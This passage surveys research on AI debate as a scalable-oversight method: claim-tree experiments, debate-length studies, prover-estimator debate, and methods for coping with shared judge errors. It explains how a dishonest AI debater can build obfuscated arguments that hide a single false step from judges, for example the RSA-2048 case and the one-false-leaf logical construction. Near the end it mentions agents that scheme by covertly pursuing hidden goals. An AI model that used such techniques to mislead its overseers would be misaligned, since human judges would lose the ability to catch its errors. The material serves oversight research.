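Joints are especially difficult when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. A judge would reasonably approve every claim, but the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

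### Ought's trees about film reviews

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested trees of different depths in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a tree to support the claim, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it. Judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered one step of the tree.

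At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step. Ought's main analysis covers 49 trees.

| Depth | Steps per tree | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
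|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

There is only weak evidence that deeper trees improve accuracy. Depth 2 gave the right answer on 34 trees and depth 1 on 33. Ought also chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results, separately for each depth. With two other rules, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% and 55%.

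The best rule at depth 2 resembled a veto. A step passed only if nearly the lowest of the judges' probabilities for it was above 23%. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims. A veto let one sceptical judge correct this shared bias, which a majority vote would have preserved.

Ought examined nine false claims that were accepted under a more ordinary rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight, some steps were too complex. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges missed this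 error in the inference from the subclaims to the claim. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to explain what was wrong with the inference.

Some leaves were misleading because they were so small. To support the claim that a film was about high-school activists, one tree quoted the phrase "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" from a review. The rest of the review showed that the characters were immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear. A judge who read the whole review might have found the question easier than one who read a single leaf.

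The same rule rejected 12 true claims. For half of them, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree to be convincing. Ought expected larger trees to help with these, but the experiment stopped at depth 2. Judges also checked every step, and debaters didn't choose which one to dispute, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debaters can find the right leaf.

### Longer debates and chains of critiques

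Two studies varied the number of rounds in ordinary debates, where the judge reads the whole transcript. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions about stories. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between one turn and three.

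Extra rounds help only if the debaters use them to add something new. When human judges reached the wrong verdict in Khan and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had chosen poor evidence in 67% of cases, and often repeated quotations from earlier rounds.

The first few rounds helped more in a newer experiment. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested a system built on the small model Qwen3-14B that judged AI safety cases. Its agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three. The score was 0.72 after five rounds, a drop too small to show that the last two did harm.

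None of these studies varied the depth or width of a claim tree, and no debate experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test, and it used chains of critiques. Two people answered an exam question, and a third critiqued both answers and gave a verdict. At the next level, someone read two of these critiques along with the original answers and gave a new verdict. Wen and colleagues compared this with a majority vote among more people, using about the same total effort.

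On school mathematics, a single answer was right 66% of the time, a majority vote among five answers 82%, and a second-level critique 91%. Across all five subjects, the second-level critique led the vote among answers by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it led a vote among first-level critiques by only 0 to 4. With 64 questions per subject, 4 points is less than three questions. Adding a third level raised accuracy by 3 points in mathematics and 6 in English, the two subjects that had one.

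When people evaluated chains of answers and critiques written by AI models, the results were mixed. In three of the four combinations of model and subject, people were less accurate at the third level than at the second. When AI models also did the evaluating, critiques at any level rarely improved much on the original answers, although the models were small by current standards.

These chains differ from claim trees because each new level gives the judge more to read and nobody narrows the question. The results therefore support spending part of a budget on people who check earlier judgments instead of on more first opinions. They don't show whether a judge gets more disputes right when debaters narrow the dispute to a smaller leaf.

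## Why can a larger tree hide a flaw from every judge?

In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the few flaws, so the honest debater cannot lead the judge to a false claim. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters in the physics debates could often build such an argument. The honest debater could then say only that any particular claim had a small chance of being false.

The judge can't reject a long argument whenever the opponent suspects a hidden flaw, because sound arguments are often long too, and a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about them. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other says contains a mistake. Checking a random claim rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, since every claim in the sound argument is true and so is almost every claim in the flawed one.

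An honest debater can defend a sound argument by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in it. Someone who understands a proof well can often tell at once which half of it contains an error, so their failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. This defence fails when the debaters would not notice a flaw, when they don't know whether they would, or when they know they would but only from long experience that they can't turn into an argument.

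### Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. In 2020, nobody had a practical way to find those primes. Quick tests can still show that a number is composite without revealing its factors.

The honest debater runs a primality test, proves a lemma, and then proves that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the dishonest debater chooses X so that the flaw seems equally likely to be in either one. A debater who could always tell which claim to attack could use the same skill to factor the number.

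The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range until each leaf is the claim that one particular number does not divide RSA-2048. The smaller prime factor is below the square root of RSA-2048, so a tree covering the numbers up to that square root would have about 10³⁰⁸ leaves, and only one would be false. Any judge with a computer could check any leaf without error by doing a single division.

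The dishonest debater can copy the honest one's complaint and say that one of the two steps in the proof must be wrong, but that they can't tell which. Both debates then end at a claim that one side calls certain and the other calls very probable.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than finding a factor, so a failed search supports the proof but is only weak evidence about the list of numbers. Judges could also learn to reject arguments of this type. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, and that seems a good solution for a proof this short. Debates are harder to judge when the dishonest argument looks like an ordinary one, as with some false proofs that mathematicians have believed for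 years.

### Exactly one false leaf

A construction in formal logic shows how a debater can spread doubt evenly over a tree of any size. The claim P ⇒ Q ("if P, then Q") is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. They choose a statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as not, and claim both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. It is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A otherwise.

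The debater can then split each claim again. To defend any claim P, they pick a new statement Q, also with a 50% chance of being true, and claim:

1. Q ⇒ P
2. (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P

These two claims together imply P. If P is true, both are true. If P is false, exactly one is false: the first if Q is true, and the second if Q is false. Splitting A with a statement B, and A ⇒ F with a statement C, gives four leaves.

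| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | B ⇒ A |
| False | False | Either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | Either | True | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | Either | False | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If the three statements are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of leaves, but exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and each has a 1/1,024 chance of being false. The dishonest debater doesn't have to write the whole tree, because a debate follows a single path and needs only ten statements.

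The version for ordinary language is looser. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or they have collected many false assumptions, from which almost anything follows.

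It is less clear that this recipe works for every false claim. In the logical version, each split makes the leaves longer and no easier to judge, so this version shows how doubt can spread but not how to reach leaves a judge can decide. The factoring example reaches such leaves, but only for one special kind of question. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the recipe may well fail for arbitrary claims under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

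### Fifty checks in 1,024 leaves

If neither debater can locate the flaw, the judge can only check leaves at random. With one false leaf among 1,024, checking 50 different leaves finds it 4.9% of the time (50/1,024).

| Leaves, one of them false | Chance that 50 checks find it | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 19.5% | 231 |
| 512 | 9.8% | 461 |
| 1,024 | 4.9% | 922 |
| 2,048 | 2.4% | 1,844 |

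A judge who starts at even odds and finds all 50 leaves true should still think there is a 49% chance that the argument is false.

More judges per leaf would not help, because the judges are already right about the leaves they see. With five judges on each of the 50 leaves, the chance of finding the flaw is still 4.9%. Spreading the same 250 judgments over 250 leaves would raise the chance to 24.4%, but only because more leaves would be checked at random.

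Splitting the leaves again doubles their number, which halves the chance that a given number of checks will find the flaw. Splitting normally helps by making each judgment easier, but these judgments were already easy.

Tree size matters much less if the conclusion can still hold when a few leaves are false. Suppose the conclusion is false only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false. If it is false, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding a false leaf, whether the tree has a thousand leaves or a million.

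This is why Barnes and Christiano trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for a random search. They believe such arguments can't justify many important decisions. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

The PSPACE and NEXP theorems apply to debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think debate can be trusted only for problems in a smaller class called MA. For these problems, someone can write out a proof of manageable length and a randomised checker can verify it. A developer who can do that much checking could skip the debate, ask both sides for their complete arguments, and have a model trained to imitate human judges look for mistakes.

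### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They give claim trees for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and there seems to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

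Honest arguments on the same questions were also large. One already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The two sides' largest disagreement about any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Doubts this small are enough for a dishonest debater to dispute the whole argument, since 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

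A second honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims before one branch reached a leaf. The honest side would probably have lost if the debate had reached one particular claim, because a good supporting quotation would have been hard to find. That side would then have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

Averaging a panel's estimates could in principle help distinguish 96% from 100%. If each judge's estimate is typically off by ten points, the average of 100 independent judges will be off by about one. But Kohli's nine AI judges were only as informative as two independent ones, which would leave an error of about seven points. Estimates can't exceed 100%, so when the true value is close to 100%, most errors are underestimates. Averaging doesn't remove this bias, which favours the debater who is spreading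 doubt.

The evidence that these flaws are hard to find is fairly weak. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find them, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. But AI debaters might be much better than people at building arguments with hidden flaws.

### Can the debaters argue about the obfuscation itself?

The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. For example, a physicist may distrust an argument because similar approaches have always become messy, and it is hard to justify that distrust to a judge one claim at a time.

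Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. Each could then quote passages from the other's text and challenge any that lacked support. This works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it doesn't help with the large arguments that recursion was supposed to make manageable.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was less sure that there would be a problem in practice. He suggested in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021) that existing techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it, though he didn't say how and described himself as very confused about the question. He also noted that the problem affects iterated amplification, a related method in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. If the model can't answer some of those, the final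 answer may be wrong, and nobody can tell without working through the whole tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, the honest side has to point to the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replaces this task with an easier one, which is to say how likely each claim is to be true. One AI system, the prover (Alice), makes the argument. The other, the estimator (Bob), only gives probabilities. It works as follows:

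1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, taking into account how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the claim above them. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
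5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that claim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the payment depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's verdict.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

In the 1,024-leaf argument, Bob can defend himself without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice splits her false claim into 32 parts, each with 32 leaves. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of zero. He thinks that exactly one part is false but has no idea which, so he gives each part a 31/32 probability of being true, or about 97%. These probabilities are consistent with his first answer. When Alice chooses a part, he gives each of its leaves 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

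The judge will find the chosen leaf true in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. If Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, she gains 1/1,024 of the maximum payment in each of those cases. In the remaining case the leaf is false, and she loses 1,023/1,024 of the maximum. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" would be no better. The hidden flaw is no longer an advantage, because Alice wins only if she knows more about its location than Bob's probabilities express.

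### Arguments that depend on tiny differences

Bob can give the same probabilities when Alice's argument is sound. He can insist that the main claim is false while conceding that every leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. Alice can then show that his estimate for any leaf is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. A dishonest estimator can therefore still spread doubt over an honest argument, which was the original problem.

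*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires Alice's honest arguments to be stable. In the revised version of the paper, an argument is stable with a factor ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the claim they support. If ρ is 4 and Bob is wrong by 80 points about the main claim, he must either be wrong by at least 20 points about some subclaim or be penalized for an inconsistency. His error can shrink by a factor of ρ in each round, so the rules multiply the stakes by ρ each round to make the penalty when he is caught outweigh whatever he gained earlier.

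*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using published research. A claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, then at least a quarter of the papers she relies on are incorrect or don't support it. Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie by checking one of them at random. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper changes the result, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

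The following figures are for a three-round debate in which each claim rests on 99 subclaims, so the tree has 970,299 leaves. The last column is the guaranteed chance of catching a lie if Bob picks a subclaim at random in each round.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |
| 50 are needed, and she says 50 are true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
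| 50 are needed, and she says 66 are true | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 50 are needed, and she says all 99 are true | 2 | 1 in 8 |

In the third case, 134 debates give a 90% chance of catching a lie somewhere in a tree with almost a million leaves. A larger tree helps here because it adds spare evidence, whereas in the first case each added claim is another place where a flaw could go unnoticed.

A newer protocol from Li and colleagues relies on Bob selecting subclaims at random. Alice answers every subclaim, and Bob either picks one for the next round or shows that her argument is too sensitive, which makes her lose immediately. He only needs to understand how the subclaims combine, not estimate anything about them. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. An honest Alice still has to know the correct answer to every subclaim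 she uses.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn what human judges think only by asking them. For an argument with 1,024 separate leaves that must all be true, their bound implies that Bob and the judge together need at least 820 answers about leaves to reach the right verdict 90% of the time. This holds even if they see the whole tree and choose each question based on earlier answers. So the 922 random checks were close to the best possible. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the problems Alice can solve.

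### What stability costs

An honest prover who can't find a stable argument may lose despite being right. But a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because Bob can still defend himself by assigning low probabilities. The method therefore tends to fail by rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones but limits its use.

Scientific claims with several lines of evidence are good candidates. So are programs with many tests, since no single test has to settle whether the code works. Mathematical proofs mostly aren't, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and leaving the less exact claims to the debate.

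Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she pointed out that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The revised condition is less strict and lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but the work required grows with them. A tree that splits each claim in two for ten rounds, with both halves always required, has a ρ of 2 in each round. Over ten rounds the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which equals the number of leaves, so the debate takes as much work as checking every leaf.

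Her reply also suggested that the honest debaters in the physics trials might have done better with different tactics, such as relying more on independent lines of evidence. She thought questions without a compact, stable argument were easy to find, but they may be fairly rare. Another hope is a protocol that recognises when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw in it. Neither of the two new protocols does this, but one that did would make some long, fragile proofs trustworthy again.

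A standard way to make an argument more stable is to support each claim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote among them. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that this works when there is enough independent evidence. The method depends on that independence, as a panel of judges does, but the protocol doesn't check for it, and it isn't clear that a judge could. If the evidence only appears independent, a false argument may pass for a robust one, so stability matters for safety as well as usefulness.

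Bob's task can also require a lot of computation. He has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. The bound on his computation grows with the cube of the number of combinations, so each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by about eight. Each claim can therefore be split into only a few subclaims, and a literal version of the 99-paper example would require far more computation than is feasible.

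The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him. It constructs his strategy step by step using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. It also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. In reply to a question, Irving explained that the method only works if Bob knows what Alice knows, and that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

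### Training small models to play the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Both started from the same Llama model with one billion parameters. The prover split the claim that a particular answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator gave probabilities for them, and the prover chose which one to continue from. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge. They checked each leaf several times, and the majority verdict counted.

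The estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities. Its accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its probability errors stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion parameters, training the largest for four days. The estimator's errors still fluctuated widely, and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

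In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the leaf had little to do with the subclaim above it. Nearly all the estimator's outputs were close to 50%, although its input included the whole passage.

Subclaims that drift from the main claim help explain why voting at the leaves wasn't enough. A majority vote can reduce random mistakes about whether a leaf is true, but a correct verdict on an irrelevant leaf doesn't help establish whether the main claim is true. Guan and Hou found that the rewards were still noisy and only weakly related to correctness. They did not compare the majority vote with single checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much voting helped.

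The training also differed from the theoretical game in that the estimator learned directly from the stronger models' verdicts on subclaims, instead of playing for the opposite of the prover's reward. This should have made its task easier, because it received the right answer for each of those claims. It still failed to improve, which suggests that the models had trouble with the reading itself, even before strategy mattered.

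Guan and Hou describe the failures as "structural rather than artifacts of scale" and blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training teaches. Yet they also list the small size of the models among the limitations that probably contributed. Their results don't settle whether model size caused the failures, because their largest model had eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The mismatch is still plausible, since the theory shows that good strategies exist but not that training will find them.

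The experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments. To save computation, Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow, which left out the long chains of claims in which flaws can hide, and they neither planted hidden flaws nor measured obfuscation. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts consistent and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and then testing the method on deep trees with hidden flaws.

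## Can a debate get round an error that all its judges share?

A debate is a shortcut for a longer procedure in which judges would answer every question at the leaves of the claim tree and a fixed rule would combine their answers. If the judges' errors make the result of the long procedure wrong, a perfectly played debate reaches the same wrong result with less work. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, therefore asks how the long procedure could still reach the right result when its judges make mistakes. Asking the same question more often removes random error, but avoiding a shared error requires asking different questions.

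Irving models a judge's answer as a random draw from a distribution that is fixed for each question. When most judges would answer a question wrongly, a larger panel makes the wrong answer more likely, so the tree has to reach its conclusion through some other question.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the things debate needs to work. People don't always provide it, as the confirmation bias in Recchia and colleagues' experiment shows. Irving wants debate to work even with somewhat worse input.

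### Letting the sceptic overwrite answers

Irving assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Before they start, Bob chooses a classifier that marks every possible question as accepted or rejected, with at most a fraction ε rejected. Whenever the debate needs the answer to a rejected question, Bob can replace the judges' answer with any answer he likes.

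If Bob is honest, he can reject the questions that judges get wrong and supply the right answers. But a dishonest Bob can reject questions that judges get right, so Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever questions he rejects.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite the answers to 100 of them. If Alice's argument needs all 100 of its leaves to be true, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one. Putting each leaf to 100 judges wouldn't help her, because when Bob overwrites a question, he replaces every judge's answer to it. But if her argument needs only a majority of 301 different leaves, and all of them are true, it survives, because 201 answers still support her after Bob overwrites 100.

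If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim is robust to errors on any fraction ε of questions. As long as the assumption about judges holds, she can't exploit their mistakes to win with a false claim, but she can lose with a true claim if no argument for it is robust enough. Prover-estimator debate has the same drawback because it requires stable arguments.

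The guarantee is weaker for real AI systems because their computing power is limited. With limited computing power, Bob can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he may not be able to cover errors that follow no simple pattern. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful still holds, "but not with confidence".

### One per cent of which questions?

The assumption is unclear unless it specifies which questions the fraction refers to. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, and that this 1% consists of questions about tests for rare conditions. For example, if a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease, though many people would guess a far higher figure.

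A debater who has learned this from many debates can turn a dispute about medical screening, airport security or fraud detection into a question of the same form. The judges could then be wrong on every leaf they see, even though they still err on only 1% of ordinary questions.

Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring to the judges. A developer can always observe the induced distribution by running debates, but may not know the natural one.

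Both choices have problems. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can reject every question about rare conditions, which protects him from Alice's trick. But trained debaters may end up asking questions so unusual that together they make up less than 1% of ordinary questions. Bob could then reject every leaf, and Alice would lose even when she is right.

If the limit applies to the leaves themselves, Bob can reject only one in 100 of them, which gives an honest Alice a better chance. But in the screening example, the judges are also wrong about the other 99. The leaves also change as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured before a round of training may be different afterwards.

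### A saved copy of Bob

Bob can't write his classifier down, because it needs a verdict on every possible question. Irving gets around this with the same trick as cross-examination, in which a saved copy of a debater answers questions without knowing what happened later. The protocol works as follows:

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff.
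3. The system draws sample questions from the chosen distribution and asks Cliff whether he would reject each one, restoring him to his saved state every time. If he rejects too many, he has broken the limit.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they need a judge's answer, the system asks Cliff about that question, and Bob may set the answer if Cliff rejects it.

The third step is inexpensive because it uses calls to an AI system and no human judgments. In a sample of 1,000 questions, a Cliff who rejects 1% would reject about 10, and one who rejects 3% would reject about 30. Restoring him each time also keeps his decisions consistent, because he can't change his mind about a question after seeing where the debate is going.

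Cliff has to work out in advance which answers Bob will need to correct, anywhere in a tree that nobody has written yet. It would be easier to build Cliff gradually, deciding what to reject as the debate moves down the tree, but the same question can come up in different branches. If two branches both depend on whether a certain thermometer is accurate, rejecting that question in one branch also affects the other, so each branch can't simply have its own share of the 1%. Irving didn't know how to solve this problem.

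### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that nobody can check ε by experiment. Developers want to use debate on questions without known answers, so they have nothing to compare the judges' answers with.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. In some cases, a team with more expertise and more time can produce better answers, and comparing these with the judges' answers gives some information about ε. The comparison also requires knowing the distribution, which is hard. It can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judges, so at best it gives a lower bound on the error rate.

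The other option is to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It gives Bob as much power to correct errors as the task allows, but the developer still wouldn't know whether that is enough.

Wei Dai also doubted that many true claims have arguments robust enough to win, and drew a comparison with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant, so Bob can reject every relevant one, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

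The earlier example has the same problem. If there are 10 million equally likely questions instead of 10,000, Bob can overwrite 100,000 answers. A majority argument then needs more than 200,000 different leaves, even if all of them are true. So it gets harder for Alice to defend any single claim as the range of questions grows.

This objection assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Making him choose earlier would stop him from aiming at one argument. An honest Bob with unlimited computing power would lose nothing, since he could reject every misjudged question in advance. But for a real AI system, this early choice would make Cliff's task even harder.

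Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes them in a predictable direction. In Irving's model, the distribution of answers depends only on the question, but a judge may answer the same question differently after a debater has flattered them for an hour. The model can allow for this by treating everything the judge has read as part of the question, but that vastly increases the number of questions over which to estimate ε.

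### Counting errors inside the argument

Two newer protocols count ε over the questions that the procedure itself asks. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a procedure ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it uses are changed. Their protocol needs only one AI system, with no opponent. The system claims a result and a set of judges' answers, and proves that those answers give that result. A checker then asks the judges a random sample of the questions. If the claimed result of an ε-robust procedure is false, more than a fraction ε of the claimed answers must be false, so the checker will probably find one with a modest sample.

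Like earlier theoretical work on debate, this approach treats the judges' answers as the truth. But robustness also protects against the judges' own mistakes. If they are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the questions in the procedure, correcting those answers wouldn't change the result. The procedure is also fixed in advance, so the AI system has less room to steer the judges towards questions they get wrong. Someone has to write the procedure first, though, which is hard for open-ended problems.

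Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for random errors but not for shared ones. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 claims to be true, and nine judges vote on each. Changing any four of the 900 answers would not change the result, but one shared error can change nine answers at once. If a conclusion instead needs only a majority of 900 different claims, all true and each judged once, it still holds after 449 answers change. Both arguments use 900 judgments, but only the second can still hold when every judge gets a claim wrong. However, many conclusions don't have that much separate evidence.

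*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made this approach more efficient by restoring the AI system to a saved state before each question. The system's answer then can't depend on what the checker asked at other points, provided the system can't keep notes in outside storage between questions.

They tested it with a judge like the six-pixel image classifier in the 2018 digit experiment. This judge was again right on 59.4% of random views. The full procedure asked it about many views of the same image and took the majority answer. For a typical image, the result would have stayed the same even if about 30% of the answers had changed. The checker needed 74 to 80 of the judge's answers, even when the full procedure used 67 million, and the chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. If the procedure could tolerate changes to only 1%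 of the answers, the checker would need about 2,800.

This shows how different questions can get round a judge's mistakes, since the classifier was wrong on many of the views but right on most. But Guan and colleagues used only images for which a small version of the procedure gave the right answer with some margin. On a typical image, the classifier was right on about 80% of views. They left out images that misled it on most views, where this approach would fail. The views were also random, whereas debaters would choose them. And for a simple majority like this, as Guan and colleagues point out, the checker could have sampled about as many views directly, without an AI system.

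### Three routes to one conclusion

A claim tree can include several separate routes to the same conclusion, so that judges answer different questions. Suppose animal studies, a clinical trial and hospital records all indicate that a drug doesn't harm the liver, and each route is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose all three routes rely on the same blood test to detect liver damage, and the test is unsuitable for this drug 8% of the time. When it is unsuitable, all three routes are wrong. If each route is wrong 10% of the time overall, it must be wrong about 2.2% of the time when the test is suitable.

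| | Independent routes | Routes with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One route is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 0.9% | 8.0% |
| Three routes that agree are wrong | 0.1% | 8.5% |

When the routes share the assumption, adding two more barely reduces the error. Agreement also becomes misleading, because three matching results are wrong about once in 12 cases, compared with once in 730 without the shared assumption.

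A debate has one advantage over a simple vote here because the opponent can make the blood test the subject of the next round. If the judge recognises an unsuitable test nine times out of ten, errors from this source fall from 8% to 0.8%. The extra round helps only if a debater notices the assumption that the test is suitable and the judges don't share it.

Irving's overwriting rule would help in that case. Bob could reject the question about the blood test and answer it himself. All three routes would then fail, and Alice would have to find one that doesn't use the test. The rule therefore rewards arguments whose routes are really separate, as long as their shared assumptions appear in the tree as questions.

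Even weak correlation between errors limits how much extra evidence helps. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity falls far below its average, gives the worst case. If 100 pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the majority is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.1, that limit rises to 5.8%, and adding more evidence of the same kind cannot bring it below 5.3%. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by an independent student, uses the same inequality to argue that correlated evidence can defeat debate's stability requirement. Its author asked readers to check the probability arguments, so it is best to treat the result as provisional.

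### Ten papers with one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) see this as a serious problem for plans to have AI systems do safety research. Under such a plan, AI agents would research whether the next generation of agents is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Someone would then have to combine the findings into a single probability that it is scheming.

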